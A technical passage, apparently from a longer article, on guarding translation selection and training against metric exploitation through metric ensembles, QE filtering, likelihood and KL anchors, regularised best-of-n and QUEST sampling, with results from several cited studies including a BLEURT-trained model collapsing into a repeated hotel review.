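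XCOMET-XXL would have been little help in telling good selections from bad ones. It scored MBR decoding with MetricX slightly above the ensemble with lexical metrics, although raters strongly preferred the ensemble. In this table, chrF did better, falling by at least 6 points for all three selections that failed to beat greedy decoding and by no more than about 2 points for those that beat it.

The results were consistent across languages. An asterisk marks a significant difference from greedy decoding.

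| Language pair | Greedy | Ensemble with lexical metrics | Ensemble without lexical metrics | QE filter, then ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 2.22 | 1.89 | 1.83 | 1.69* |
| Chinese to English | 2.56 | 2.49 | 2.53 | 2.55 |
| English to Swahili | 1.03 | 0.75* | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| English to Hausa | 1.02 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| English to Hindi | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.70* |
| English to Malayalam | 1.74 | 1.31* | 1.28* | 1.39* |

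All 18 ensemble results are better than greedy decoding, six of them significantly. None of the 24 attempts with a single metric gave a significant improvement. For Chinese to English, though, the ensembles only prevented damage. Using MetricX alone raised the error score to 3.15, while the ensembles scored roughly the same as greedy decoding.

A larger ensemble wasn't clearly better. Raters judged the output of the ensemble with all 14 metrics for two language pairs, and it scored 2.07 for English to German and 2.43 for Chinese to English. The ten-metric ensemble scored 1.89 and 2.49.

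Kovacs and colleagues also scored the ensembles' translations with metrics that weren't in the ensembles. The ensemble without lexical metrics contained no version of XCOMET or CometKiwi, yet its translations scored higher on both families than those produced with any single metric from outside the two families. On XCOMET-XL, they scored 80.8, compared with 80.0 for COMET22, the best of those single metrics. This is weaker evidence than the human ratings because COMET22 was in the ensemble and is related to both families. On chrF, a larger ensemble of non-lexical metrics scored 55.6, above the best single neural metric (55.3) but below greedy decoding (57.2).

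The Chinese passage about the unshipped order shows that an ensemble can avoid an error its member metrics make individually. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL each chose a translation that falsely said the item was out of stock. The ensemble with lexical metrics chose "The seller said not yet, it will be shipped in the afternoon," and the one without them chose "The seller said no, it won't be shipped until this afternoon." The rater found no accuracy errors in either. Given the human reference, MetricX still scored the false translation above both, but MetricX-QE and COMET22 did not.

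Each ensemble's choice had 2 error points for other reasons, compared with 1 for the greedy translation, so the ensembles again avoided damage but did not improve on greedy decoding. Filtering with MetricX-QE and then using MetricX failed on this passage because it chose the "is not yet ready" translation, which received 5 error points for accuracy.

### Adding lexical metrics

A lexical metric measures quality poorly, but its errors differ from those of a neural network. Although it may give a good paraphrase a low score, it always counts a changed digit as a mismatch. It therefore complements a learned metric that is insensitive to errors in numbers and names.

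The human ratings give little sign that including lexical metrics helped. The ensembles with and without them scored 1.27 and 1.28 overall, with the same number of accuracy errors, and each did better in three of the six language pairs. The ensembles also differed in whether they included CometKiwi22, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the lexical metrics. MetricX-QE and the COMET variants in both ensembles may already have caught most of the errors that chrF would have caught.

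In *BLEU Meets COMET*, Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023) tested how well a weighted average of normalized BLEU, chrF and COMET scores detects critical errors. They used DEMETR, a set of 31,000 English translations, each paired with a copy containing one deliberate mistake. A metric passes if it scores the version without the mistake higher. They also measured how well the metrics' scores matched professional MQM ratings of ordinary translations, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation.

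| Metric | Correct on critical errors | Correct on all errors | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 79.3% | 78.5% | 0.150 |
| chrF | 90.8% | 87.2% | 0.176 |
| COMET | 95.8% | 93.7% | 0.321 |
| Weighted average of the three | 96.9% | 95.1% | 0.317 |
| COMET with lexical scores as inputs | 97.0% | 95.6% | 0.323 |
| COMET with word-level match labels | 96.5% | 96.2% | 0.334 |

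Both lexical metrics were worse than COMET at spotting critical errors, but averaging them with COMET eliminated about a quarter of COMET's failures. This worked only because they failed on different examples than COMET did. However, the average agreed slightly less well with human ratings of ordinary translations.

In the last two rows, COMET itself learns how to use the lexical information. One version gives COMET the BLEU and chrF scores as extra inputs. The other aligns the candidate with the reference, labels each piece of a word as matching or not, and gives COMET these labels along with the text. Both versions beat the simple average on all errors and on agreement with raters, but they require retraining the metric.

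Results were mixed on a second test set, ACES, which covers 68 kinds of error in 146 language pairs. Scores run from −1, where the metric always prefers the wrong translation, to 1, where it never does. The weighted average was better than COMET at detecting omissions (0.83 against 0.70) and untranslated text (0.89 against 0.71). It was worse on translations that are more specific than the source (0.18 against 0.27) or less specific (−0.04 against 0.08). With the errors weighted by severity, the totals were almost identical, 9.81 and 9.83.

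These tests used human references, which give a lexical metric an advantage. In MBR decoding, chrF instead compares a candidate with other samples. If most of them have the wrong hour, chrF will give higher scores to candidates with that wrong hour.

Lexical metrics also pull the output toward common, often literal wording. Soetedjo and colleagues give an example in which MBR decoding with chrF translated "postpone" into German as *postponieren*, an imitation of the English verb, where the reference has *verschieben*. The ensemble's translation of the sentence about the unshipped order was likewise almost identical to the greedy one. The neural metrics in an ensemble can counteract this pull, but a candidate with elegant, unusual phrasing will still rank lower on every lexical metric.

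### How much to filter

Filtering samples with a QE metric before MBR decoding can remove common errors that MBR decoding alone would choose, and MBR decoding can then reject rare errors that QE reranking alone would choose. Suppose that 96 of 128 samples mistranslate *eventuell* as "eventually" and the QE metric gives them low scores. Keeping the 32 highest-scoring samples leaves only correct translations for MBR decoding. Now suppose that three samples drop the "not" from the instruction about the tablets and that the QE metric scores them highest. They pass the filter, but MBR decoding will probably reject them because they are only three of the 32 that remain. The method fails if the QE metric gives its highest scores to an error that is also common. If 32 samples had dropped the "not" and scored highest, MBR decoding would have had no correct translation to choose.

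The number of candidates kept, $N$, controls the balance between the two stages. With $N = 1$, the method is QE reranking, and with $N$ equal to the size of the pool, it is ordinary MBR decoding. Kovacs and colleagues tried several values of $N$. They filtered candidates with MetricX-QE, adding AfriCOMET-QE for African languages, and then applied MBR decoding with an ensemble of MetricX, COMET22, BLEURT and YiSi. Neither stage used XCOMET-XXL or chrF.

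| Candidates kept | MetricX-QE (lower is better) | COMET22 | XCOMET-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.67 | 86.6 | 85.9 | 55.9 |
| 32 | 0.60 | 86.5 | 86.0 | 55.1 |
| 16 | 0.53 | 86.2 | 86.0 | 54.1 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 85.9 | 85.8 | 53.0 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 51.5 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 84.6 | 84.5 | 49.5 |

As the filter became stricter, the MetricX-QE score kept improving while the other scores eventually fell, as one would expect if the selection was increasingly exploiting the QE metric. Raters evaluated only the version that kept 32 candidates, which did as well as the best single-stage ensemble. Keeping 32 also saves computation, since each reference-based metric needs 1,024 calls instead of 16,384 if those candidates also serve as the pseudo-references.

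### Choosing members and weights

A weak metric can make an ensemble worse. Suppose the best metric has errors with standard deviation $s_1$ and a second metric has larger errors, with standard deviation $s_2$. If the correlation between them is $c$, giving the second metric a small weight reduces the total error only if

$$
c < \frac{s_1}{s_2}
$$

A metric whose errors are twice as large as the best metric's is therefore useful only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.5. Even if the errors are independent, the two metrics shouldn't get equal weight. Equal weights would raise the error variance to $1.25\,s_1^2$, while weights of 80% for the best metric and 20% for the other would lower it to $0.8\,s_1^2$.

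Kovacs and colleagues found some dilution of this kind when they compared MBR scores with human ratings of translations that had already been selected. Averaging XCOMET-XXL with XCOMET-XL gave a lower rank correlation than XCOMET-XL alone in three of six language pairs (0.324 against 0.336 for Chinese to English). But adding COMET22 to the two metrics raised the correlation slightly, by at most 0.024, in five of the six language pairs, even though COMET22 alone did worse than the two averaged together in all six.

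Weights can be fitted to human ratings, as Glushkova and colleagues did with a set of MQM ratings. The combination that matched best gave COMET 93% of the weight, chrF 4.5% and BLEU 2.5%. But such weights suit the translations that the raters saw. If few of those contained wrong numbers, giving weight to a metric that detects them would have done little to improve the match. Optimization makes such errors more common, so the lexical metrics may need more weight for selecting translations than for ordinary evaluation. A developer can test this by having raters score the translations selected under several weightings. Tuning the weights to maximize another automatic metric, as Fernandes and colleagues did with COMET, makes that metric part of the objective.

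Average rank gives every metric equal weight, so a family of similar metrics counts for more when more of its members are included. Four metrics in the ten-metric ensemble were lexical, and two of those, chrF and chrF++, are nearly the same. The 14-metric ensemble included six members of the wider COMET family. One remedy would be to average the ranks within each family first and then across families, so that adding another version of COMET doesn't increase the family's weight. Kovacs and colleagues didn't test this. They also chose the metrics for several of their ensembles, including the two best known from the human ratings, partly by license, keeping only those that allow commercial use. A better combination may therefore exist.

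### Training on several rewards

Ensembles can also supply the reward for training the model itself. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* describes a recent example in which Google's team used MetricX-24 and a Gemma model trained to mark MQM errors, both without a reference. Another reward model scored how natural the text sounded, and a further reward compared the output with a machine-generated reference.

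MetricX gives one score for a whole translation, so every token in it gets the same reward. The error-marking model marks which words are wrong, and the team used the standard MQM weights to convert these marks into rewards for individual tokens. It then added the two kinds of reward when calculating how strongly to reinforce each token. If the model writes "6 p.m." for "4 p.m.", the penalty can fall on the number.

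Raters found improvements in seven of ten language pairs, but that doesn't show whether MetricX alone would have done better or worse. In evaluation research, *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) uses MBR decoding to choose among several possible error annotations of a translation. It similarly proposes combining utilities for marked errors with utilities for whole sentences to reduce metric bias.

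An ensemble may matter even more in training than in selection, because a metric's small biases accumulate over many steps. A later section describes training runs in which combining metrics prevented collapse.

### Errors that every metric misses

Suppose each of four metrics misses a certain kind of error in 20% of the translations that contain it. If they miss it independently, all four miss it only 0.16% of the time. If they miss it for the same reason, all four miss it 20% of the time, and the ensemble is no safer than any one of them. None of the rules for combining scores can fix this, because every metric ranks the bad translation highly.

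Shy-hunyuan-MT's failure in Egyptian Arabic at WMT25 may be an example. Probably none of the three rewards used to train it strongly penalized Modern Standard Arabic.

Soetedjo and colleagues regard ensembles as an external workaround and propose cleaning up a single metric's scores instead. Their method, SVD-MBR, takes the table of scores for every candidate against every pseudo-reference and normalizes it. It then uses singular value decomposition to split the table into simple patterns and rebuilds it from only the strongest few. MBR decoding averages the rebuilt scores. In their experiments, this improved scores on a range of off-target metrics when the utility metric was neural, but worked less well with lexical metrics.

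The method should remove erratic errors, such as one odd comparison that raises a candidate's average. It is less likely to remove consistent errors. If a metric overrates a candidate by the same amount against every pseudo-reference, the error raises a whole row of the table, which is a simple pattern that the method keeps. An ensemble can correct such an error if at least one of its metrics detects it.

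Before relying on an ensemble, developers can check whether its metrics miss the same errors. They can take several hundred good translations, damage each in one known way, such as changing a number or deleting a negation, and record how often each metric scores the damaged copy lower than the original. If only one metric detects an error, the combining rule needs to give that metric enough influence, which makes median rank a poor choice. If no metric detects it, the objective needs an explicit check or a retrained metric.

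## Keeping the base model's likelihood in the score at decoding time

An ensemble can't correct an error that all of its metrics miss. The probability that the base model assigns to each translation it writes provides separate evidence. A translation with an excellent score but a tiny probability may be one of the odd texts on which metrics are least reliable. A selection rule can therefore weigh the score against the probability, which favors translations closer to the base model's usual output. This also penalizes many good translations, because they are improbable too.

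### Deriving the anchor

Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the base model gives to translation $y$ of some source text, and let $s(y)$ be its metric score. Instead of looking for the single highest-scoring translation, one can look for a distribution $\pi$ over translations that has a high average score without moving far from $p$:

$$
\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[s(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)
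$$

A small candidate pool limits this divergence indirectly, as an earlier section explained. Here $\beta$ puts a direct price on it. The divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/p(y))$ over outputs drawn from $\pi$, so the two terms combine into one sum:

$$
-\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\, \log \frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}}
$$

Now define

$$
\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p(y)\, e^{s(y)/\beta}
$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective then equals $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise. The best distribution is therefore $\pi^*$, the base model's distribution tilted toward high scores.

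For any two translations $a$ and $b$,

$$
\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} + \frac{s(a)-s(b)}{\beta}
$$

So $\beta$ is the number of metric points needed to offset a drop in probability by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). A translation 100 times less probable than another must score $4.6\beta$ points higher on the metric to tie with it.

In the first Ulm example, the metric scored translation A at 85, B at 89 and C at 84, although B has the wrong hour. Suppose the base model rarely writes B and most often writes C, the clumsier of the two correct translations.

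| Distribution | A | B | C | Most probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38% | 2% | 60% | C |
| Tilted, β = 10 | 40% | 3% | 57% | C |
| Tilted, β = 2 | 43% | 17% | 41% | A |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 22% | 65% | 13% | B |
| Tilted, β = 0.5 | 1% | 99% | 0% | B |

When $\beta$ is large, the metric has little effect on the choice, but when $\beta$ is small, the translation the metric scores highest is chosen however improbable it is under the base model. A, the best translation, is the most probable under the tilted distribution only when $\beta$ lies between 1.36 and 2.19. Sampling from this distribution is riskier than taking its most probable member, because at $\beta = 2$ sampling still produces a translation with the wrong hour one time in six.

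### Reranking by a weighted sum

The most probable candidate under $\pi^*$ is the one with the highest $s(y) + \beta \log p(y)$. Finding it adds almost no computation to ordinary reranking, because the model already computes the log-probabilities while it generates the candidates.

However, $\log p(y)$ adds up a negative number for every token, so it favours short translations. If every token has a probability of 0.7, a translation of 10 tokens has a log-probability of −3.6 and one of 14 tokens has −5.0. The usual remedy is to divide by the length $|y|$:

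$$
\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C}\; s(y) + \beta\,\frac{\log p(y)}{|y|}
$$

This rule no longer solves the problem above exactly, and it weakens the penalty for a single bad token. In the sampling example, the model gave "4" a probability of 0.70 and the wrong hour, "6", a probability of 0.015. The log-probabilities differ by 3.8, but that is only 0.32 per token in a translation of 12 tokens. To have the same effect, $\beta$ would need to be 12 times as large.

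*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) tested the version without length normalization on general requests to an assistant. That version did only slightly better than choosing the response with the highest reward. For one request, the penalty $-\log p(y)$ ranged from 627 to 5,870 across 128 responses. Much of that spread probably comes from length, and it could easily outweigh the reward.

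They also point out that this penalty treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as completely different outputs. In their data, a response's log-probability was almost uncorrelated with its distance from the centre of the sample, measured with sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning).

In translation, Fernandes and colleagues included the model's log-likelihood in their tuned reranking. Raters preferred this reranking to beam search, but we can't tell from their ratings how much the log-likelihood contributed.

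### Weighting pseudo-references by probability

In MBR decoding, the base model's probabilities already have some influence, because probable translations turn up more often in the sample. Freitag and colleagues kept duplicates in their pools for this reason and saw no need to add the probabilities again. But in a small sample, how often a translation appears only roughly reflects its probability.

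Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation*, remove the duplicates and use the model's own probabilities as weights:

$$
\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h \in C}\; \sum_{r \in R} p(r)\, u(h, r)
$$

Ordinary MBR decoding gave the three Ulm translations equal weight and chose B. With weights of 0.38, 0.02 and 0.60 instead, C scores 89.2, A 85.0 and B 84.4, so B falls from first to last. C has the right hour, though it is not the best translation.

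This ties the output to the base model's likelihood less strongly than a penalty on the candidate itself would. The weights apply only to the pseudo-references, so an improbable candidate can still be chosen if the metric scores it as close to the probable pseudo-references.

Jinnai and colleagues prove that this weighting has the smallest KL divergence from the model's distribution of any weighting of the sampled texts. They also prove that the resulting error in a candidate's expected score is at most $u_{\max}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where $u_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value the metric can take. The proofs assume that the exact probabilities are available and the metric is bounded. They concern closeness to the model's distribution, so they don't show that the output is closer to what people would prefer.

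The bound is also loose. The divergence equals minus the logarithm of the total probability of the distinct samples. If they cover half of the model's distribution, the divergence is 0.69 and the bound is $1.18\,u_{\max}$, which doesn't constrain a metric that runs from 0 to 1. The samples would have to cover more than 61% of the distribution for the bound to fall below $u_{\max}$, and a long sentence has far too many possible translations for them to cover that much.

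The method helped most when there were few samples. It raised BLEU for German to English from 32.8 to 34.1 with 8 samples, but only from 35.8 to 35.9 with 256, using epsilon sampling and BERTScore (a metric that compares the meanings of words in context) as the utility metric. With COMET as both the utility metric and the evaluation metric, the gain was less than 0.1 points. With BLEURT in both roles, the score fell by more than a point in both language pairs tested. A lower utility score does not necessarily mean worse translations, but the paper reports no scores from other metrics or human ratings for these runs.

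Weighting by probability also carries over the model's bias toward short texts. In news summarization, summaries averaged 87% of the reference length with ordinary MBR decoding and 78% with the model-based version. A corrected version multiplies each pseudo-reference's weight by $e$ for every token, which raised the average to 85%. This correction assumes that the model underestimates the probability of every text by a factor of exactly $e$ per token.

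Soetedjo and colleagues found that exploitation persists under model-based MBR. With COMET as the utility metric and 256 pseudo-references, model-based MBR raised COMET by 8.05 points over the baseline and lowered BLEU by 0.81, while ordinary MBR decoding raised COMET by 8.00 and lowered BLEU by 0.50. The pattern was the same with BLEURT. This is unsurprising, because the weights correct for chance variation in which pseudo-references the system drew, which is already small with 256 of them, and do not correct the metric's own errors.

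### An MBR term as the anchor

Because log-probability had worked poorly as an anchor, Jinnai and colleagues replaced it in their 2024 study with the average similarity between a candidate and the other samples:

$$
\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C}\; s(y) + \beta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{y' \in C} U(y, y')
$$

Here $N$ is the number of samples. The paper used the cosine similarity of two responses' embeddings as $U$, but $U$ could be any reference-based metric. With $\beta = 0$, this is best-of-n selection, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches MBR decoding.

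A mixture of QE reranking and MBR decoding can be better than either alone, as the flight and tablets examples show, where each method got one sentence wrong. In the flight example, the correct translation led by 8 points on QE and trailed by 10 on the MBR average, so the mixture picks it if $\beta$ is below 0.8. In the tablets example, the correct translation trailed by 4 points on QE and led by 10 on the MBR average, so the mixture picks it if $\beta$ is above 0.4. With $\beta$ between 0.4 and 0.8, the mixture gets both sentences right.

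The paper proves that maximizing the added term is the same as minimizing the Wasserstein distance to the sample. This distance is the lowest total cost of turning one distribution into another, and the proof defines the cost of moving from one text to another as $-U$. A rule that always returns $y$ puts all its probability on that text, so there is only one way to move the probability, and the distance is the average cost. The result justifies calling the term an anchor, but it doesn't establish that texts near the sample are good.

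The term tracked closeness to the sample far better than log-probability did. Its correlation with distance from the centre ranged from −0.57 to −0.85 on assistant responses, depending on the number of embedding dimensions. On German-to-English translations, where COMET supplied both the embeddings and the similarity, it ranged from −0.39 to −0.67.

Jinnai and colleagues sampled up to 128 responses per request from two language models, selected among them with one reward model and judged the selected responses with a more accurate one. The anchored rule beat both best-of-n and MBR decoding in most settings, but its advantage disappeared when the selecting reward model agreed closely with the judge. The study used no human raters and did not test the rule on translation. The rule added about 2 seconds per request to 134 seconds of generation, but comparing candidates with COMET or MetricX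 would take much longer than comparing embeddings.

### Choosing at random from the top of the pool

Sriraman and Block keep the search close to the base model without using its probabilities. Their regularized best-of-n draws $N$ candidates, sorts them by score and returns one at random from the best $N/M$. With $M = 32$, it picks one of the top eight when $N = 256$ and one of the top 32 when $N = 1{,}024$, so increasing $N$ doesn't make the selection more extreme. No output becomes more than about $M$ times as probable as under the base model, whereas ordinary best-of-n can multiply an output's probability by $N$.

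In the earlier example, a severe error occurs in 1% of samples and always gets the highest metric score. Best-of-n with 256 candidates returns the error 92% of the time. The regularized rule with $M = 32$ returns it about 32% of the time, however large the pool becomes. Lowering that to 4% requires $M = 4$, so the developer still has to tune $M$.

The guarantee concerns the win rate, which is how often the selected output is truly better than a random sample from the base model. Up to a constant factor, the rule's win rate falls short of that of any chosen rival model by at most

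$$
\mathcal{E}_M + M\varepsilon + \frac{1}{N}
$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the rate at which the metric and true quality disagree about which of two base-model samples is better. $\mathcal{E}_M$ measures how much of the rival's output is more than $M$ times as probable under the rival as under the base model. Only the last term depends on $N$, and it shrinks as $N$ grows, so a larger pool never weakens the guarantee. For ordinary best-of-n, the corresponding error term grows with the number of candidates.

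The proof assumes that outputs have a true order of quality, that the base model can produce whatever the rival produces, and that the metric is usually right about pairs of ordinary samples. Translation metrics may not meet the last condition. In tests by Naskar and colleagues, metrics and raters agreed on only 51% to 61% of pairs, though some of that disagreement is noise in the ratings. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.4, $M\varepsilon$ would exceed 1 from $M = 3$ onward, and the bound would be uninformative because a shortfall in win rate can't exceed 1.

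Win rate also counts a slightly clumsy translation and a dangerous one as the same kind of loss. The paper is purely theoretical, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the standard choice when developers can tune $n$.

### Sampling from the tilted distribution

A fixed pool may contain few of the translations with high probability under $\pi^*$. *QUEST* (Faria, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead samples directly from a tilted distribution by repeatedly revising one translation, a method called Metropolis–Hastings sampling.

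1. The model writes an initial translation $y$.
2. The system picks a random position in $y$, keeps everything before it and has the model rewrite the rest, which gives a proposal $y'$.
3. The system scores $y'$ and accepts it with probability

$$
\min\left\{1,\; e^{(s(y')-s(y))/\beta}\,\frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right\}
$$

4. If it rejects the proposal, it keeps $y$. Either way, it returns to step 2.

The base model's probability cancels out of the formula because the same model serves as the anchor and writes the proposals, so it already proposes improbable texts rarely. In the Ulm example with $\beta = 2$, suppose the model rewrites the whole sentence each time and all translations have the same length. The system always accepts a move from A to B and accepts the reverse move only 14% of the time. But the model proposes B in 2% of steps and A in 38%, so in the long run B makes up 17% of the output,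 as in the table.

The theory guarantees that the samples eventually follow the target distribution from any starting point, provided that every text is reachable from every other and the process doesn't cycle. The guarantee doesn't specify how many steps are enough, and Faria and colleagues used 128. They found that most accepted changes came near the end of the sentence, so an error in the first few words can remain for a long time.

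Most of the QUEST experiments used a target proportional to $e^{s(y)/\beta}$, without the base model's likelihood $p(y)$. In a preliminary comparison on English and Russian, adding $p(y)$ gave similar quality and slightly less variety. The main experiments used CometKiwi as the score and XCOMET as a separate metric that was not part of the target, with two translation models and four language directions. QUEST gave a better combination of quality and variety than ordinary sampling in six of the eight cases. For German to English, ordinary sampling did better on XCOMET even though QUEST had raised CometKiwi scores, which may be a sign that QUEST was exploiting CometKiwi.

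The method produces a varied set of good translations rather than one best translation. No human raters judged the results. The revisions must run one after another. Producing 128 samples for each of 2,000 source texts took about six hours on one GPU, compared with one hour for ordinary sampling.

### Good translations can be improbable

The best evidence against giving the base model's likelihood a large weight is the human evaluation by Freitag and colleagues, in which MBR decoding with BLEURT beat beam search. They tested two versions of BLEURT. The table shows each set of translations' average log-probability under their English-to-German model and its MQM error score.

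| Translations | Log-probability | MQM (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | −11.5 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | −11.2 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF | −13.2 | 2.14 |
| MBR with YiSi | −11.4 | 2.45 |
| MBR with BLEURT, older version | −18.7 | 1.57 |
| MBR with BLEURT, newer version | −24.4 | 1.66 |
| Human translation | −38.0 | 0.39 |

Only the two BLEURT versions were significantly better than beam search, and their translations were much less probable under the model. The newer version's log-probability was 12.9 lower than beam search's, which makes its translations about 400,000 times less probable. Selection had raised the BLEURT score by 7.4 points, so an anchor that subtracted more than about 0.6 points per unit of lost log-probability would typically have reversed the choice. The human translation was by far the best and also the least probable.

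Low probability isn't a sign of quality either. In a second evaluation, where raters scored translations from 0 to 6, reranking with two versions of COMET-QE selected translations with log-probabilities of about −32. Raters gave them 4.05 and 3.44, compared with 4.47 for beam search and 4.67 for MBR decoding with BLEURT. Including a likelihood term in the score might have excluded some of the bad translations, but Freitag and colleagues didn't try it.

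The result also depends on the base model. With a model a quarter of the size, MBR decoding with BLEURT lowered the rating from 4.31 to 3.55. An unusual sample from a weak model is probably more often a bad translation than one from a strong model, so a weak model's likelihood may need more weight in the score.

Setting a minimum probability for each token, as epsilon sampling does, may work better than favoring probable sentences in general. The minimum excludes very unlikely words but still allows a translation to use many moderately unusual ones, as human translators do.

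### Errors that the model finds probable

A likelihood term can penalize only text to which the base model assigns low probability. Freitag and colleagues give the example of a German sentence saying that an outbreak came "mit Ansage", meaning that people could have seen it coming. Beam search translated the phrase literally as "with announcement", and the sentence had a log-probability of −2.8. Two human translators wrote "predictably" and "on cue", and their sentences had log-probabilities of −18.1 and −18.7. Without length normalization, a correct translation would have to outscore the literal one by more than $15\beta$ metric points to be chosen.

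The same happens with *eventuell* in the flight example, where the base model's likelihood adds to the wrong translation's advantage. The likelihood can also favor omissions, because leaving out a difficult phrase often makes a sentence more probable. It acts as one more member of an ensemble and helps only where its errors differ from the metric's.

### Tuning the weight

The utility metric can't be used to choose $\beta$, because adding an anchor never raises the winner's score on that metric. There is no standard value. Jinnai and colleagues tried values from 0.000001 to 20 on 1,000 development requests. The best value ranged from 0.05 to 20, depending on the dataset and the reward model, partly because reward models use different scales. For one reward model, the best value on every dataset was 20, the highest tried, so the true optimum may be higher.

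The best weight also depended on how reliable the metric was. It was close to zero when the rank correlation between the selecting reward model and the judge was 0.66, and between 0.1 and 1 when the correlation was between 0.20 and 0.29. This suggests using a larger weight for languages and text types where the metric agrees less with raters.

Trying many weights takes little extra compute, because a developer generates and scores one pool for each source text, then re-sorts it for every value of $\beta$. As $\beta$ rises, the winner changes from the candidate with the highest score to the one the anchor ranks highest, usually with only a few others in between. The Ulm example has three winners over the whole range. The rating procedure for choosing a pool size therefore works here too, and a few rated translations per source text cover every weight.

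Jinnai and colleagues needed as few as 10 development requests to find a weight that beat best-of-n, but their judge was a reward model. Human ratings are noisier and severe errors are rare, so several hundred source texts are a more realistic minimum for translation. The developer should also compare the lengths of the selected and greedy translations, since a drop in length as $\beta$ rises suggests that the anchor is rewarding omissions.

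## Using likelihood and KL penalties when training toward a metric

Picking the best of $n$ samples makes an output at most $n$ times as probable as it was under the base model, but training has no such limit. If the base model writes a bad output once in a million attempts, best-of-256 selection returns it at most 0.026% of the time. If each training step raises that output's odds by 1%, the trained model will write it half the time after about 1,400 steps.

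Training can only reinforce texts that the model samples, so the model must first sample the bad output or something close to it. But it can reach that output in stages, because each rewarded output changes what it samples next. The model also uses the same parameters for all source sentences, so a high score for an output on one sentence can make the same output more likely for others.

### A collapse under BLEURT

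Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, showed how far this can go. They first trained small translation models on human translations in the usual way. They then fine-tuned them with minimum risk training, an older relative of today's reinforcement learning. For a source $x$ with human translation $y$, this method minimizes the expected loss over a set of candidates $C$:

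$$
\sum_{\hat{y} \in C} P(\hat{y} \mid x)\,\Delta(\hat{y}, y)
$$

Here $P$ is the model's probability for a candidate, and $\Delta$ is larger when the metric gives the candidate a lower score. Beam search generated 12 candidates per sentence.

They kept the checkpoint with the highest score on whichever metric they were optimizing. The table shows how scores changed when that metric was BLEURT. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative.

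| Direction | Steps to highest BLEURT | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 5,750 | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| English to Chinese | 3,500 | +29.0% | −96.8% | −349% |
| English to Finnish | 1,400 | +2.2% | −51.2% | −8.0% |
| Chinese to English | 550 | +1.7% | −7.1% | +12.0% |
| Finnish to English | 250 | +0.3% | −3.7% | +1.0% |
| German to English | 100 | +0.4% | −1.3% | +2.6% |

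The German model had stopped translating. It produced the same hotel review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and the same review with one letter capitalized for another 386. The review praises the location and the staff and includes a nonexistent German word for "helpful". BLEURT scored it 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against a wish for sunshine.

Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the model's training data, which would have made such sentences easy for it to generate. They suspect BLEURT doesn't penalize these sentences because its own training data have a similar bias, but they didn't test this directly.

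BARTScore had the same flaw as BLEURT. It rates a text by how likely a language model is to generate it, and a German-to-English translation model trained to optimize it repeated "Mallorca!" over and over. Training to optimize COMET caused no such collapse, though it lowered BLEU by 15% for English to German.

The choice of checkpoint made the damage worse. Early in the English-to-German run, before the collapse, COMET rose along with BLEURT, while BLEU slipped. Stopping when COMET began to fall would have kept a working translation model.

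### Mixing in likelihood or adding a metric

Yan and colleagues tried two repairs on the English-to-German model. One was to keep training on the human translations at the same time:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}
$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}}$ is the minimum risk loss above. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$ is the ordinary likelihood loss, the negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token of the human translation. A model that always writes a hotel review assigns the human translation almost no probability. If the average probability of its tokens fell from 0.3 to 0.001, for example, the likelihood loss would rise from 1.2 to 6.9 per token.

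As the share of likelihood loss grew, the other metrics fell less and less, until they no longer fell. The best results came with $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, where BLEU and BERTScore stayed about level and the learned metrics rose.

The other repair was to average BLEURT with a second metric, either BERTScore or COMET. Both combinations prevented the collapse. Averaging with COMET raised scores on COMET and a related metric, UniTE, by about 14.5%, but the COMET increase is weak evidence of improvement because COMET was part of the objective. The BERTScore combination provides better evidence because it also raised scores on COMET and UniTE, neither of which was in its objective.

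BERTScore helped as the second metric because it did not have BLEURT's blind spot, even though both build on the pretrained network BERT and their scores are strongly correlated. BERTScore matches the candidate with the reference word by word, and an unrelated hotel review matches badly.

Yan and colleagues checked for repetition by measuring the entropy of the sentence frequencies in the test output, $-\sum_i f_i \log_2 f_i$, where $f_i$ is the share of the output that sentence $i$ makes up.

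| Translations | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Trained on BLEURT alone | 6.58 |
| Trained on BLEURT and BERTScore | 11.55 |
| Trained on BLEURT and COMET | 11.55 |
| Human references | 11.55 |

About 96 sentences used equally often would give an entropy of 6.58. The maximum for 3,003 translations is $\log_2 3003$, or 11.55, so the models trained on two metrics repeated almost nothing. High entropy doesn't show that the translations were good, since 3,003 different bad ones would also reach the maximum. The paper does not report the entropy for the mixed loss.

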